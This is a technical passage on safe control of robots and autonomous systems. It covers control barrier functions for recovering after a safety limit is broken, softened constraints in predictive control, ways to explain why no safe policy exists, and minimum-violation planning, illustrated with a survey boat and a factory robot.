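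The proof doesn't cover the model's judgement either. In a test with written descriptions of air taxi flights, GPT-4 classified 89% of the dangerous situations and 10% of the harmless ones as needing intervention. In the other 11% of dangerous situations, the aircraft would have continued towards the hazard even though a recovery was available. The fast detector can also miss an anomaly, and then the system doesn't query the larger model. In a driving simulation, one version of the detector caught 95% of the anomalies and a smaller version caught 69%.

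Sinha and colleagues leave open what the robot should do if the model's answer comes too late. A developer could choose a default recovery set in advance, such as the nearest open field. All the recovery trajectories are still feasible after K steps, so the drone could go there without waiting for the model.

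## Returning to safe operation after a limit has been broken

A verified fallback protects a system only as long as the model of that system is right. A gust of wind, a sensor error or a shove can push the system past a limit, and the controller then has to bring it back. Recovery takes time in continuous control, so a recovery guarantee has to specify how fast the violation shrinks.

Suppose a survey boat must stay out of a shipping lane. Let x be the boat's distance past the edge of the lane in metres, so the safety condition is x ≤ 0. The controller sets the boat's velocity across the edge, u = dx/dt, which can be at most 1 m/s in either direction.

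### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h gives each state a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the boat, h = −x. The controller may use only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant, here 0.5 per second.

Inside the safe set, this limits how fast the boat can approach the lane. From 1 m away it may approach at no more than 0.5 m/s, from 10 cm away at no more than 5 cm/s, and at the edge it may not approach at all. Outside the safe set, h is negative, so the right-hand side is positive and h has to rise. If the boat is 2 m into the lane, it must head back at 1 m/s or more.

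Solving the inequality gives h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt). From h = −2, the bound on the violation is 0.27 m after 4 seconds and about 1 cm after 10, but it never reaches zero. The boat may recover faster than the bound requires, but a controller usually picks the permitted command closest to the one its task needs. If the task is in the lane, the boat will recover only as fast as the inequality requires.

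*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) proves that a system outside the safe set moves back toward it. The proof uses a function V that equals −h outside the set and 0 inside, where h is the barrier function. V is positive during a violation and keeps falling, so it is a Lyapunov function, the standard tool for proving that a system settles down. The proof covers only the region where some available command satisfies the barrier condition. Earlier barrier functions grew without limit near the boundary of the safe set. According to the survey *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), engineers typically prefer h because it is well defined outside the set, where recovery begins.

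### Getting all the way back

To return in a finite time, the boat has to keep moving as it nears the edge. Srinivasan, Coogan and Egerstedt (2018), in *Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Finite Time Control Barrier Certificates*, use a condition that outside the safe set amounts to

dh/dt ≥ γ|h|^ρ, with γ > 0 and 0 ≤ ρ < 1

The system then returns to safety within T = |h(0)|^(1−ρ) / (γ(1−ρ)). With γ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, a boat 2 m into the lane leaves it within 5.7 seconds. When the boat is 1 cm from the edge, it still has to move at 5 cm/s, ten times as fast as under the first condition.

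The disadvantage is that the required speed changes steeply close to the boundary, so the controller may chatter, switching rapidly between commands. *Finite-time Convergent Control Barrier Functions with Feasibility Guarantees* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by aiming past the boundary. It applies the ordinary condition to h − r instead of h, where r is a positive margin. The system approaches h = r without reaching it, but crosses h = 0 on the way. If the boat aims for a line 1 m outside the lane and α is one third per second, it begins moving back at 1 m/s and leaves the lane within 3.3 seconds.

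In a simulation, a robot had to reach a safe circle within 6 seconds while avoiding four obstacles. It succeeded from all ten random starting positions without exceeding its speed limits. In a comparison run with an older finite-time method, the robot hit an obstacle because it had too little time left to turn away. The new method so far covers only systems whose commands change h immediately, like the boat's. This excludes a car whose controller commands acceleration, which changes the car's speed first and its position only later.

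### A failed optimization or no recovery

At each moment, the controller solves an optimization problem to find the best command that satisfies both the barrier condition and the boat's speed limit. Suppose the boat is 5 m into the lane. The condition requires u ≤ −2.5, but the boat can move at only 1 m/s, so no command satisfies both and the problem is infeasible. Yet at full speed the boat would be out of the lane in 5 seconds.

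A steady current into the lane can change this. The table assumes that the controller knows the current.

| Position and current | Speed through the water that the condition requires | Return at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m in, no current | 1 m/s (feasible) | 2 s |
| 5 m in, no current | 2.5 m/s (infeasible) | 5 s |
| 5 m in, 0.6 m/s | 3.1 m/s (infeasible) | 12.5 s |
| 5 m in, 1.2 m/s | 3.7 m/s (infeasible) | never |

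The solver returns the same error in the last three rows, but the state is unrecoverable only in the last row, where the boat loses 0.2 m every second even at full speed.

A developer who mistakes the error for proof that no recovery exists may switch the boat off when it could still return. It is better to have the controller use the command that raises h fastest whenever the condition is infeasible. The developer can also change the condition. With α = 0.2, the condition requires only 1 m/s at 5 m in still water, though it becomes infeasible again further out. Xu and colleagues allow αh to be replaced with any strictly increasing function that is zero at h = 0, so the developer can choose one that levels off below the boat's top speed.

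Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Constricting Tubes for Prescribed-Time Safe Control*, give a test for whether a deadline is achievable. Their controller relaxes the limit just enough to include the current state, then tightens it steadily until the original limit applies again at the deadline. The fastest rate at which any command can raise h in a state is what they call the barrier authority, σ. If the limit tightens at a constant rate, the controller always has a suitable command exactly when

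T ≥ |h(0)| / σ_min

where σ_min is the lowest authority anywhere within the relaxed limit. For the boat in still water, σ is 1 m/s everywhere and the shortest deadline from 5 m is 5 seconds, the true minimum. In the strongest current, σ is −0.2 m/s and no deadline works.

A negative σ doesn't always mean that recovery is impossible, as their own pendulum example shows. A motor is supposed to hold the pendulum upright, and h decreases as the pendulum moves farther from upright or speeds up. If the pendulum is far enough from upright and still moving away, no command can raise h at that moment. But the motor is stronger than gravity at every angle, so it can stop the pendulum and bring it back up. The test also fails whenever the pendulum is momentarily at rest, because σ is then zero. For systems with momentum, a developer may therefore need to compute backwards from the safe set to find which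 states are unrecoverable.

### Choosing the shape of a recovery

*Prescribed Time Higher Order Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of recovery. In finite-time recovery, the duration depends on the starting state. In fixed-time recovery, the duration has the same upper bound for every starting state, and in prescribed-time recovery, the user chooses that bound. *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking* (Chen, Cassandras and colleagues, 2026) makes h reach zero exactly at the chosen time. The designer specifies a curve for h to follow, and an optimizer adjusts the curve's shape to the system's limits.

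The curve's shape matters even when the deadline is long. Suppose the boat has 10 seconds to cover its 5 m, which is twice as long as it needs. At a constant speed, it needs to travel at 0.5 m/s. With a curve that covers more of the distance early, it might need to start at 1.16 m/s, which is faster than it can go.

Chen and colleagues apply this to automated vehicles in a roundabout. When a vehicle passes from one segment to the next, its gap to a vehicle it will merge with is often too small. The vehicle only has to restore the gap before the merging point, so a gradual recovery can save energy. But with an exact recovery time, the violation lasts until that time by design. This would be a bad choice for a robot standing too close to a person, because the robot should move away as soon as it can.

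A controller should also keep the system inside the safe set after returning it there, so the time of first return is not enough to judge recovery. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) compares controllers for a system that starts outside its safe set. One that estimated the unknown parameters and kept a margin for error returned the system in 0.53 seconds, within the proven bound of 2.32 seconds, and kept it inside. One without a margin returned the system in 0.71 seconds, but the system left again, and at the end of the 5-second test its violation was about four times as large as at the start.

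### Softened limits in predictive control

A model predictive controller has a similar problem. If a disturbance pushes the system past a limit, every plan starts with a violation, so no plan is feasible. The controller then can't supply a command and needs a backup controller, as *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) explains. Errors in the model or in the estimate of the current state can have the same effect.

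The usual remedy is to soften the limit. The planner replaces x ≤ 0 with x ≤ ξ, where the slack variable ξ ≥ 0 measures the violation, and adds a penalty for ξ to the cost it minimises. The penalty must be large enough to prevent avoidable violations. Suppose the boat's task is easiest 1 m into the lane, and its cost at position x is (x − 1)². The table shows where the boat goes if the planner adds λξ or λξ² to this cost.

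| Weight λ | Penalty λξ | Penalty λξ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 m into the lane | 0.5 m into the lane |
| 2 | at the edge | 0.33 m into the lane |
| 9 | at the edge | 0.1 m into the lane |
| 99 | at the edge | 0.01 m into the lane |

A weight of 2 is enough for the linear penalty to keep the boat out of the lane. The quadratic penalty leaves some violation at every weight, because a small enough violation always adds almost nothing to the objective. A penalty is exact if it leaves no slack whenever the original problem has a solution. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) proves that a linear penalty is exact above a finite weight, and *BP-MPC* (2023) combines a sufficiently large linear penalty with a quadratic one.

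*A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (2022) points out that a problem with softened constraints can still be infeasible if the plan must end in a fixed terminal set. It also warns that a very large quadratic penalty can make existing controllers less stable.

### Proving that the slack disappears

Even when a softened problem always has a solution, the system may not return to safety. The proof of recursive feasibility reuses the previous plan, shifted by one step, so a violation that was three steps ahead is now two steps ahead with the same slack. This does not prove that the total slack shrinks.

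*Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) makes two changes that fill this gap. It uses a safety filter, which corrects another controller's commands much as a post-shield corrects a learner's.

One change is to make the limits stricter for later steps of the plan. Suppose the boat has to stay 0.1 m further from the lane with each planned step. A state 0.5 m into the lane then needs a slack of 0.8 m at the third step but only 0.7 m at the second, so shifting the plan by one step reduces the slack.

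The other change handles plans too short to reach the terminal set. Wabersich and Zeilinger give the last planned state its own barrier function, which one more command can always improve. They add its violation to the total with a large weight.

At each step, the filter does the following:

1. It computes the smallest total slack with which a plan exists.
2. Among the plans that need no more slack than this, it chooses the one whose first command is closest to the other controller's command.
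3. It carries out that command.

Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the smallest total slack is a control barrier function, which they call a predictive control barrier function. It is zero in states from which the system has a plan without violations. Elsewhere it falls at each step, so the system converges to those states. It can cover many more states than the terminal barrier function alone, which engineers often know only for a small region. Wabersich and Zeilinger demonstrate it in simulations of a simple linear system and a vehicle.

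The theorem holds only if no further disturbance occurs and the plan ends where the terminal barrier function still applies. The solver can find an answer even when these conditions aren't met. Whereas the boat's optimization failed, a softened problem without a fixed terminal set would produce the command "full speed back" at every step in the 1.2 m/s current while the boat drifted further into the lane. A developer should therefore have the system check whether the total slack is falling, as well as whether the solver succeeded.

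### Repeated disturbances

Xu and colleagues also examine disturbances that the controller doesn't account for. The system still converges to the safe set if the disturbance is small enough and fades out towards the boundary, but converges to a somewhat larger set if the disturbance persists. For example, an unknown current of 0.1 m/s could hold the boat 0.2 m into the lane, because the condition requires a return speed of 0.1 m/s at that distance. Aiming at least 0.2 m past the edge would compensate for the current.

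Sudden pushes can add up. Suppose waves push the boat 1 m into the lane every two seconds, starting when it is at the edge, and the boat returns only as fast as the first barrier condition requires. It never gets back to the edge before the next push, and its violation just after each push approaches 1.6 m. At full speed, it would get back one second after each push. If the pushes came every half second, it would drift further into the lane even at full speed.

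Sometimes a system with limited power can't stay in the desired set. *Filtering for Liveness* (2026) considers the weaker requirement of returning to the set regularly, for instance to an area where a robot can measure its position. This is reasonable for navigation but too weak for a safety condition.

### Several limits at once

A system may be able to satisfy each limit alone but not all of them together, as *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) notes for limits on states and commands. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that certain sets of barrier conditions never conflict, but it assumes that commands can be arbitrarily large, which isn't true for a boat with a small motor.

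A developer can soften some of the conditions but has to choose which. Xu and colleagues keep the safety condition strict and let the controller fall short of its task. If the developer adds slack to the safety condition too, the solver finds a command, but that command may be unsafe, as *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out.

When several conditions are violated, Srinivasan and colleagues require a weighted sum of the h values to rise until all of them are positive, rather than requiring every h to rise at once. One condition can then get worse for a while so that another can improve. This gives the controller more commands to choose from, but it is suitable only for conditions that may safely get worse for a time.

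Even a condition that nobody wants to soften can block a recovery. Suppose a sandbar lies between the boat and the edge of the lane. The barrier condition for the lane requires the boat to move towards the edge, and the one for the sandbar forbids it to move any closer to the sandbar. Together they make the problem infeasible, although the boat could travel along the lane until it passes the end of the sandbar and then leave the lane. A barrier condition constrains only how h changes at the present moment, so finding this route requires a planner that looks far enough ahead.

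## Explaining before deployment why no safe policy exists

A specification is unrealizable if no policy can satisfy it against everything the environment may do. A planner that reports only this leaves the developer to find the reason, often by changing one rule after another until the specification becomes realizable. Other tools report more, and what they report affects what the developer does next.

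Tumato produces no policy for the factory robot whose stop command may fail, because when the robot is at the charger with its belt running, no action is certain to restore safety in the next step. The table shows five reports a developer might get about this failure. They are illustrations, not the output of an existing tool.

| What the developer gets | Text of the report |
|---|---|
| The state without a recovery | At the charger with the belt running, no action is certain to restore safety in the next step. |
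| The smallest set of conflicting requirements | These cannot all hold: belt off at the charger, belt off in the corridor, recovery in one step, stop command may fail. |
| A way for the environment to win | Somebody leans on the switch while the robot is charging. The robot sends the stop command, and the belt keeps running. |
| A repair | Allow two steps for a recovery. The robot can then drive through the corridor to workstation 2. |
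| A proof | A list of the three available actions, each with an outcome that leaves the belt running where it must be off. |

### Naming the state

Tumato lists the four states for which it found no solution. They differ only in battery and load, which don't affect the problem, so a tool could merge them into "at the charger with the belt running". The tool would drop one variable at a time from a state's description and check that every matching state still lacks a recovery. In a model with thousands of states, this could shorten a long list to a few readable lines.

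The developer can tell where to look from the name of the state, but not whether the rule, the deadline or the belt is at fault.

### Impossible in any case, or only with bad luck

In *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors*, Raman and Kress-Gazit call a specification "unsatisfiable" if the robot can't meet it in any environment. They reserve "unrealizable" for specifications that the robot can meet in some environments but not all.

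Their examples involve a robot in a house. If the robot has to visit the porch but must never be on the porch, the specification is unsatisfiable. If it has to be on the porch one step after hearing a whistle, it can comply as long as the whistle never sounds, but the specification is unrealizable because the whistle may sound while the robot is in the bedroom, which isn't next to the porch.

The robot at the charger has an unrealizable specification in this narrower sense because the stop command might work, so it makes sense for the developer to find out why the command fails and how often. Without any stop command, a one-step recovery would be unsatisfiable, and the developer would have to change the machine or the requirements.

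Raman and Kress-Gazit also distinguish deadlock, where the environment can leave the robot without any permitted next step, from livelock, where the robot can obey its rules forever but the environment keeps it from a goal. Their program reads specifications in structured English and highlights the sentences that cause the failure. It works roughly as follows:

1. It checks whether the rules for the starting state and for a single step contradict each other.
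2. It looks for contradictions that appear only after several steps. If every possible sequence of events leads to deadlock, the rules are unsatisfiable. If only some do, they are unrealizable.
3. If the robot can avoid deadlock, the program adds the goals one at a time until no controller exists. It then blames the goal it added last.

One of their specifications is for a game of hide-and-seek. The robot counts until it hears a whistle, then seeks the other player, and hides once it has found them. It must never hide and count at the same time. No controller can satisfy these rules, because if the robot senses that it has found the other player while still counting, one rule makes it hide and another makes it keep counting until the whistle. The person who wrote the rules probably didn't consider that the robot might find the other player before it starts seeking.

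### The smallest set of conflicting requirements

Highlighted sentences can include some that have nothing to do with the conflict. An unrealizable core excludes these. It is a set of requirements that no policy can satisfy together, but that becomes realizable if any one is dropped. Raman and Kress-Gazit describe earlier work that computes such cores by removing unhelpful constraints one after another. A simple version tries removing each requirement in turn and puts it back only if the remaining ones are realizable without it. The requirements left at the end form a core.

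For the robot at the charger, we can split the belt rule into one rule for the charger and one for the corridor. The robot could stay where it is without the charger rule, or drive to the corridor without the corridor rule. A longer deadline would let it continue to workstation 2, and a reliable stop command would let it stop the belt. All four items therefore belong to the core. A rule that the robot's beacon must stay on would not belong to the core as long as the beacon is on.

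For each check, the program must solve a synthesis problem, which means working out whether a suitable policy exists. For arbitrary formulas of linear temporal logic, this takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, as *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) explains. Practical tools therefore often accept only a restricted form called GR(1), in which assumptions and guarantees consist of starting conditions, rules for single steps, and goals to reach again and again. Solving these takes time polynomial in the number of states, but that number can itself be exponential, as Ye and Ruess (2024) point out in *Efficient Reactive Synthesis*.

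A specification can have several cores. Suppose somebody bumps into the robot at the charger, which starts the belt and switches off the beacon. With the unreliable stop command and a deadline of one step, there are two minimal sets of conflicting rules:

- the belt rules for the charger and the corridor
- the belt rule for the charger and the beacon rule

A reliable stop command resolves only the conflict between the two belt rules. The other conflict remains because no single action can both stop the belt and switch on the beacon. If the tool shows only the first conflict, the developer may pay for a better stop command and still have no safe policy.

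A core also doesn't show which requirement to change. Dropping the belt rule for the charger would resolve both conflicts, but it's the rule that protects people there.

### Conflicts between numbers

*Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues, 2016) does something similar for continuous control. Signal temporal logic can express requirements about numbers and time, such as keeping a car's speed below a limit for the next two seconds. A model predictive controller translates these requirements and the equations of motion into constraints for a solver.

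If no solution satisfies every constraint, the solver can return an irreducible infeasible set, which is a set of constraints that cannot all be satisfied together but could be if any one were removed. When the survey boat was 5 m inside the shipping lane, the barrier condition required a velocity of −2.5 m/s or less, but the motor could not bring it below −1 m/s. These two constraints form an irreducible infeasible set, regardless of how many others the controller has.

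A single requirement produces constraints for many moments, so Ghosh and colleagues trace each constraint to the requirement it came from. When a car in one of their simulations couldn't change lanes safely, the infeasible sets contained 39 constraints, but the proposed repair changed only two requirements, the limits on acceleration and speed.

### Playing against the environment

A counterstrategy shows how a conflict between rules arises, which a list of the conflicting rules doesn't. It specifies behavior for everything outside the robot's control that makes the robot fail, whatever policy it follows.

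Some counterstrategies are hard to understand on paper, so Raman and Kress-Gazit turn them into a game. The user moves the robot on a map, where forbidden rooms appear in black, and the program chooses what the robot senses.

In one game, a robot has to keep visiting the porch of a house. It starts on the deck and can reach the porch either through the kitchen or through the bedroom and the living room. It must not enter the kitchen when it senses a person or the living room when it senses a fire, and it never senses both at once. Whenever the robot is on the deck, the program shows it a person. When the robot moves to the bedroom, the program replaces the person with a fire. The user can move the robot back and forth forever without reaching the porch.

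No finite recording of this would prove that the task is impossible, because the robot breaks no rule and might still get through on the next move. Playing the game lets users try any way out they think the program has missed. At the charger, the game would end after one move, because the belt may still be running whether the user chooses to stop it, drive to the corridor or charge.

### Short explanations for a missing shield

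A complete counterstrategy may be too large to read, so Rodríguez and colleagues search for the shortest sequence of events that shows why a safety shield can't exist. An unconditional explanation is a fixed list of environment moves that leads to a violation whatever the system does. In a conditional explanation, the environment's later moves depend on what the system did earlier.

In their smallest example, the environment chooses a whole number x in each round, and the system answers with a whole number y. There are two rules:

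- If x is less than 2, then y must be greater than 1 in the next round.
- If x is 2 or more, then y must be less than x in the same round.

The environment chooses 1 and then 2. In the second round, y must be a whole number greater than 1 and less than 2, and no such number exists.

To find such explanations, the program tries one round, then two, and so on. For two rounds, it asks a solver whether one of these statements is true:

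- Unconditional: ∃x₀ ∃x₁ ∀y₀ ∀y₁ (some rule is broken)
- Conditional: ∃x₀ ∀y₀ ∃x₁ ∀y₁ (some rule is broken)

In the conditional version, x₁ comes after y₀, so the environment may choose x₁ after seeing the system's first answer. If the statement is true, the solver also supplies the environment's moves.

A conditional explanation can be shorter than an unconditional one. In another example, the shortest conditional explanation takes two rounds and the shortest unconditional one takes four. The environment starts with 7. If the system answers with a negative number, its next number must be above 9. The environment then chooses 10, which requires the system's next number to be below 10. If the system's first answer is zero or more, its next number can be at most 9. The environment then chooses 18, which requires that number to be above 18. The system loses in both cases because it cannot meet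 both requirements.

The paper prints this strategy with a mistake. It has the environment choose 10 whenever the first answer is below 5, but the condition should be "below 0". Against the printed strategy, the system could answer 3 and then 9 without breaking a rule. A program that checked the explanation against the rules would have found the mistake.

Rodríguez and colleagues measured the search on 16 specifications, two versions each of eight industrial benchmarks. They compared a method that works directly with the numbers to one that first translates them into true-or-false variables. The translation took another 3 to 7 seconds, which the table does not include.

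| Explanation | Maximum steps | After translation | Directly with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 10 | 0.01 to 0.03 s | 0.26 to 0.44 s |
| Unconditional | 50 | 0.4 to 0.6 s | 0.5 to 0.9 s |
| Unconditional | 100 | 8 to 14 s | 11 to 19 s |
| Conditional | 10 | 341 to 5,343 s | 493 to 7,837 s; 5 gave no result |
| Conditional | 20 | 475 to 6,563 s; 8 gave no result | 681 to 7,029 s; 13 gave no result |

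Searching for an unconditional explanation therefore takes little computation, but many unrealizable specifications don't have one, so finding none doesn't prove that a specification is realizable. For safety rules, the conditional search will find an explanation for any unrealizable specification if it covers enough steps. Twenty steps may be too few, since they cover only four seconds if the rules use intervals of 0.2 seconds.

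The two kinds of explanation can also reveal different problems. In a drone example, the unconditional explanation shows that the wind in the model is so strong that the drone hits an obstacle whatever it does. In the conditional explanation, the drone recovers from a gust, and then a stronger gust pushes it the other way. If real wind doesn't change direction that quickly, the developers can restrict the wind in the model, but if it does, they have learned about a real danger before the first flight.

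### Repairs that change the requirements

Ghosh and colleagues also propose repairs. Their program adds slack to the numbers in the conflicting requirements, looks for the smallest total slack that makes the problem solvable, and writes the result back into the specification. If a conflict remains, it repeats the process with the next infeasible set.

This works well for an aircraft's power supply. If one generator fails, the controller has to reconnect an essential circuit to the other generator within 100 milliseconds. Each switch can take up to 80 milliseconds, and the controller must wait until one switch is open before closing another, so the circuit can be without power for up to 160 milliseconds. The program outputs two alternatives: assume that each switch takes at most 40 milliseconds, or allow an outage of 160 milliseconds. An engineer can then check whether faster switches are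 available and whether the equipment can tolerate the longer outage.

The smallest repair isn't always the best. In another example, two cars approach an intersection and must never both be inside a box one metre wide around its centre. The controlled car also has to accelerate at between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s². The program's repair keeps the acceleration requirement and shrinks the box, moving one side in by 26 cm and another by 7 cm. The cars still don't collide in the simulation, but they have less room. The other option is to keep the box the same size and let the car accelerate at only 0.68 m/s².

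The program chooses the smaller box because its changes total 0.26 + 0.07 = 0.33, which is less than the 0.82 change needed in the acceleration limit. But this compares metres with metres per second squared, so the result depends on the units. With distances in centimetres, the program would have chosen the slower car. Developers can weight each requirement or forbid changes to it, and they should do this for safety requirements before looking at any proposals.

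A repair may also require something the machine can't do. When a car gets stuck in the middle of a left turn as the light turns red, the program isn't allowed to change the traffic rules, so it raises the limit on acceleration from 1 to 11.9 m/s², which is greater than the acceleration of gravity. If the original limit describes what the car's engine can do, changing the number doesn't help.

### Assuming the hazard away

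A specification usually has the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system gives these guarantees". A program can therefore make an unrealizable specification realizable by weakening the guarantees or strengthening the assumptions. Strengthening the assumptions may not solve the actual problem, because the real environment may not meet them.

Ghosh and colleagues give an example with two cars in a race. If the other car starts at 0.5 m/s or faster, the controlled car must always travel at 0.5 m/s or more. The other car starts at 0.55 m/s and the controlled car starts at rest, so the requirement fails immediately. If the developer gives changes to the assumption a lower weight, the program raises the threshold for the other car's starting speed from 0.5 to 0.56 m/s. The other car starts below this new threshold, so the speed requirement no longer applies to the controlled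 car. The program can also find a better repair, which applies the requirement only after the first 0.6 seconds, giving the controlled car time to accelerate.

Ye and Ruess derive missing assumptions from failed consistency checks. In their example, the system must produce an output one step after each input, but must never produce it twice in a row. It cannot meet both requirements if it receives two inputs in a row, so they suggest assuming that it never does. That is reasonable if the input comes from a sensor that needs time to reset, but not if it comes from a button, which somebody will press twice in a row.

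In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other. No environment can then meet them, so every controller satisfies the specification. Raman and Kress-Gazit give an example in which the robot would stay on the porch forever. Their program warns the user when a controller has no transitions between states, so that the user doesn't mistake a useless controller for a successful result.

A policy would exist for the robot at the charger if the developer assumed either that the stop command never fails or that nobody starts the belt while the robot is charging. A developer can test a repair by restoring the original failure, in which the robot is at the charger, the belt is running and the stop command doesn't work. With a deadline of two steps, the specification still covers this case and the robot drives to workstation 2, but adding either assumption excludes the case from the specification.

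An assumption is acceptable if somebody makes it true, for example by putting a locked cover over the switch. The system should also check during operation that the assumption still holds.

### Excuses

In *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010) keep the rules and actions fixed and look for a small change to the starting state that would make a plan possible. They call such a change an excuse. For example, a household robot that can't tidy the kitchen might report that it could if the kitchen door were unlocked. The idea came from a robot whose sensors often missed objects. Users would learn much more from being told which object the planner needed than from being told that no plan exists.

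An excuse may not change anything that could make the goal true directly. For example, it would be useless to say that a robot could reach the kitchen if it were already there. Göbelbecker and colleagues then rank the remaining excuses. Suppose a robot is in a hall with locked doors to rooms 1 and 2. It has to reach room 1, but the key to room 1 is in room 2 and the key to room 2 is in room 1.

- An acceptable excuse changes no more than necessary. Moving both keys to the hall is unacceptable because moving either one is enough.
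- A good excuse doesn't merely state something that the robot could have achieved with another change. "Door 1 is unlocked" is a poor excuse because the robot could unlock the door itself if it had the key.
- A perfect excuse is a good one with the lowest cost, according to costs that somebody has assigned to the changes.

Several good excuses can still exist, and some explain each other. If door 2 were unlocked, the robot could fetch the key to room 1 and then get the key to room 2. If it had the key to room 2, it could unlock door 2. The method counts both excuses as good. If excuses can add only a limited number of new objects, deciding whether any excuse exists is about as hard as planning.

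One limitation is that the method finds no excuse for the robot at the charger, where the goal is to restore safety in one step. An excuse may not change the belt or the location, because changing either could make the goal true directly. That leaves only the battery and the load, and changing them does not help.

The method also assumes that actions have deterministic effects. If the developer replaced the unreliable command with a variable for whether the stop relay works, the method could report that the robot would recover if the relay worked. But the developer would first have to suspect the relay to include it in the model.

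None of these methods would propose a second switch that cuts power to the belt, although that may be the best solution. Göbelbecker and colleagues considered changing the available actions but decided against it because there are far more possible changes to actions than to the starting state.

### Proofs that another program can check

A developer might redesign a machine because a planner found no policy, so the developer needs to know that the planner is right. Users can check a plan by following its steps, but they have to trust a planner blindly when it claims that no plan exists, as *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2018) points out. To discourage guessing, a planning competition for unsolvable problems had a rule to disqualify planners from a domain for false claims of unsolvability.

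In *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017) let the planner supply a certificate that no plan exists. The certificate is a set of states that contains the starting state but no goal state, and that no action leads out of. Planners use traps of this kind to detect dead ends. Such a certificate exists exactly when there is no plan, because if no goal state is reachable, the set of all reachable states is a certificate.

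Suppose the factory robot has no stop command and both workstations are closed. The certificate could be "in the corridor or at the charger, with the belt running", which covers eight states. All eight are unsafe, and neither driving between the two places nor charging leads out of the set, so recovery is impossible.

The checking program represents the set and each action as logical formulas and tests whether one formula follows from another, so it doesn't have to go through the states one by one. For several common kinds of formula, checking takes polynomial time in the size of the certificate and the planning problem. Eriksson and colleagues report that checking takes a lot of computation but is feasible in practice.

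Their certificates cover only deterministic actions. When outcomes are uncertain, a weaker condition is enough to show that recovery isn't guaranteed. Every available action must have at least one outcome in the set, because that outcome could occur every time. With a deadline, the state must include the number of steps remaining. For the robot at the charger with one step left, the certificate reduces to the list of three actions in the table of reports.

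A counterstrategy can also serve as a proof. *Natural Synthesis* (2026), which uses large reasoning models for synthesis, describes how a program can check separately, for each assumption in a specification, that the counterstrategy meets the assumption and prevents the system from keeping all its guarantees. Such a check is especially useful when a language model proposes the answer, because the developer can rely on the check instead of the model.

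Sometimes a tool finds neither a policy nor a proof that none exists. *Accelerating Protocol Synthesis and Detecting Unrealizability with Interpretation Reduction* (2025) tested the program PolySemist on 123 unsolvable problems, created by introducing mistakes that a reasonable user might make. PolySemist proved that 80 had no solution and timed out after an hour on the other 43. Another tool, Scythe, recognised only 16 as unsolvable. A report should therefore distinguish "no policy exists" from "the search found none in time".

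### Whether the reports help people

We have much less evidence about how developers use such reports than about how fast programs can compute them. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that shorter and less conditional explanations seem easier for people to interpret, but they didn't test this with people. Ghosh and colleagues didn't test their reports with people either. Raman and Kress-Gazit write that after three moves of the game with the fire, it should be clear to the user why the task is impossible. This is plausible for a house with six rooms, but less so for a factory with thousands of states.

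A useful experiment would give developers the same faulty specification with different reports and measure how long they take to repair it. It should also count how many repairs still cover the original hazard, because a report that leads developers quickly to a convenient assumption could be worse than no report.

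## Acting and alerting people when no recovery is left

Careful design reduces the number of states without a guaranteed recovery, but the system will still reach some of them, because parts break and people do things that no model includes. It must then choose an action, even if that is only to stand still, and alert someone.

Refusing a task is the easiest choice, but it works only while the system is somewhere safe. If the factory robot discovers at workstation 2 that its stop command no longer works, it can refuse to leave, because its belt is allowed to run there. Once it is in the corridor, refusing the next delivery doesn't help. Aircraft have the same problem throughout a flight. *Minimum-Violation Traffic Management for Urban Air Mobility* deals with ground hubs that manage air taxis, and notes that a hub can't always guarantee every safety constraint. A hub can refuse a take-off,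 but an aircraft already flying needs somewhere to go.

### Breaking the least important rule for the shortest time

Safety rules may also differ in importance, as *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out. Minimum-violation planning gives each rule a penalty and looks for the plan with the smallest total.

*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) uses rewards instead of penalties. A plan earns a requirement's reward only if it satisfies that requirement from beginning to end. The algorithm finds the plan with the highest total reward in one search, whereas trying every combination of ten requirements would take 1,024 searches. In one example, a car leaves its lane to pass a parked car because avoiding a collision is more important than staying in the lane.

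After a violation, though, all-or-nothing rewards are as little help as the LTL formula G b, because every plan has already broken the rule.

Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, solve this by measuring how long a plan breaks each rule:

level of unsafety = priority of the rule × duration of the violation

The duration of a violation is the shortest total time that would have to be cut from the plan for the rest to satisfy the rule. The rules are also sorted into classes ranked by importance. The planner adds up the levels within each class and compares plans by the most important class first, moving to the next class only to break a tie. If two plans tie in every class, it chooses the faster one.

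Tumato has no solution for the state in which a bump in the corridor has started the factory robot's belt and switched off its beacon. In the following ranking, the belt rule is in the first class and the beacon rule is in the second. Both rules have priority 1, and switching on the beacon takes as long as stopping the belt.

| Rank | Plan | Belt rule broken for | Beacon rule broken for |
|---|---|---|---|
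| 1 | Stop the belt, then switch on the beacon | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Switch on the beacon, then stop the belt | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Drive to workstation 2, then switch on the beacon | 10 | 11 |
| 4 | Switch on the beacon and leave the belt running | forever | 1 |

If both rules were in the same class, the first two plans would tie at 3.

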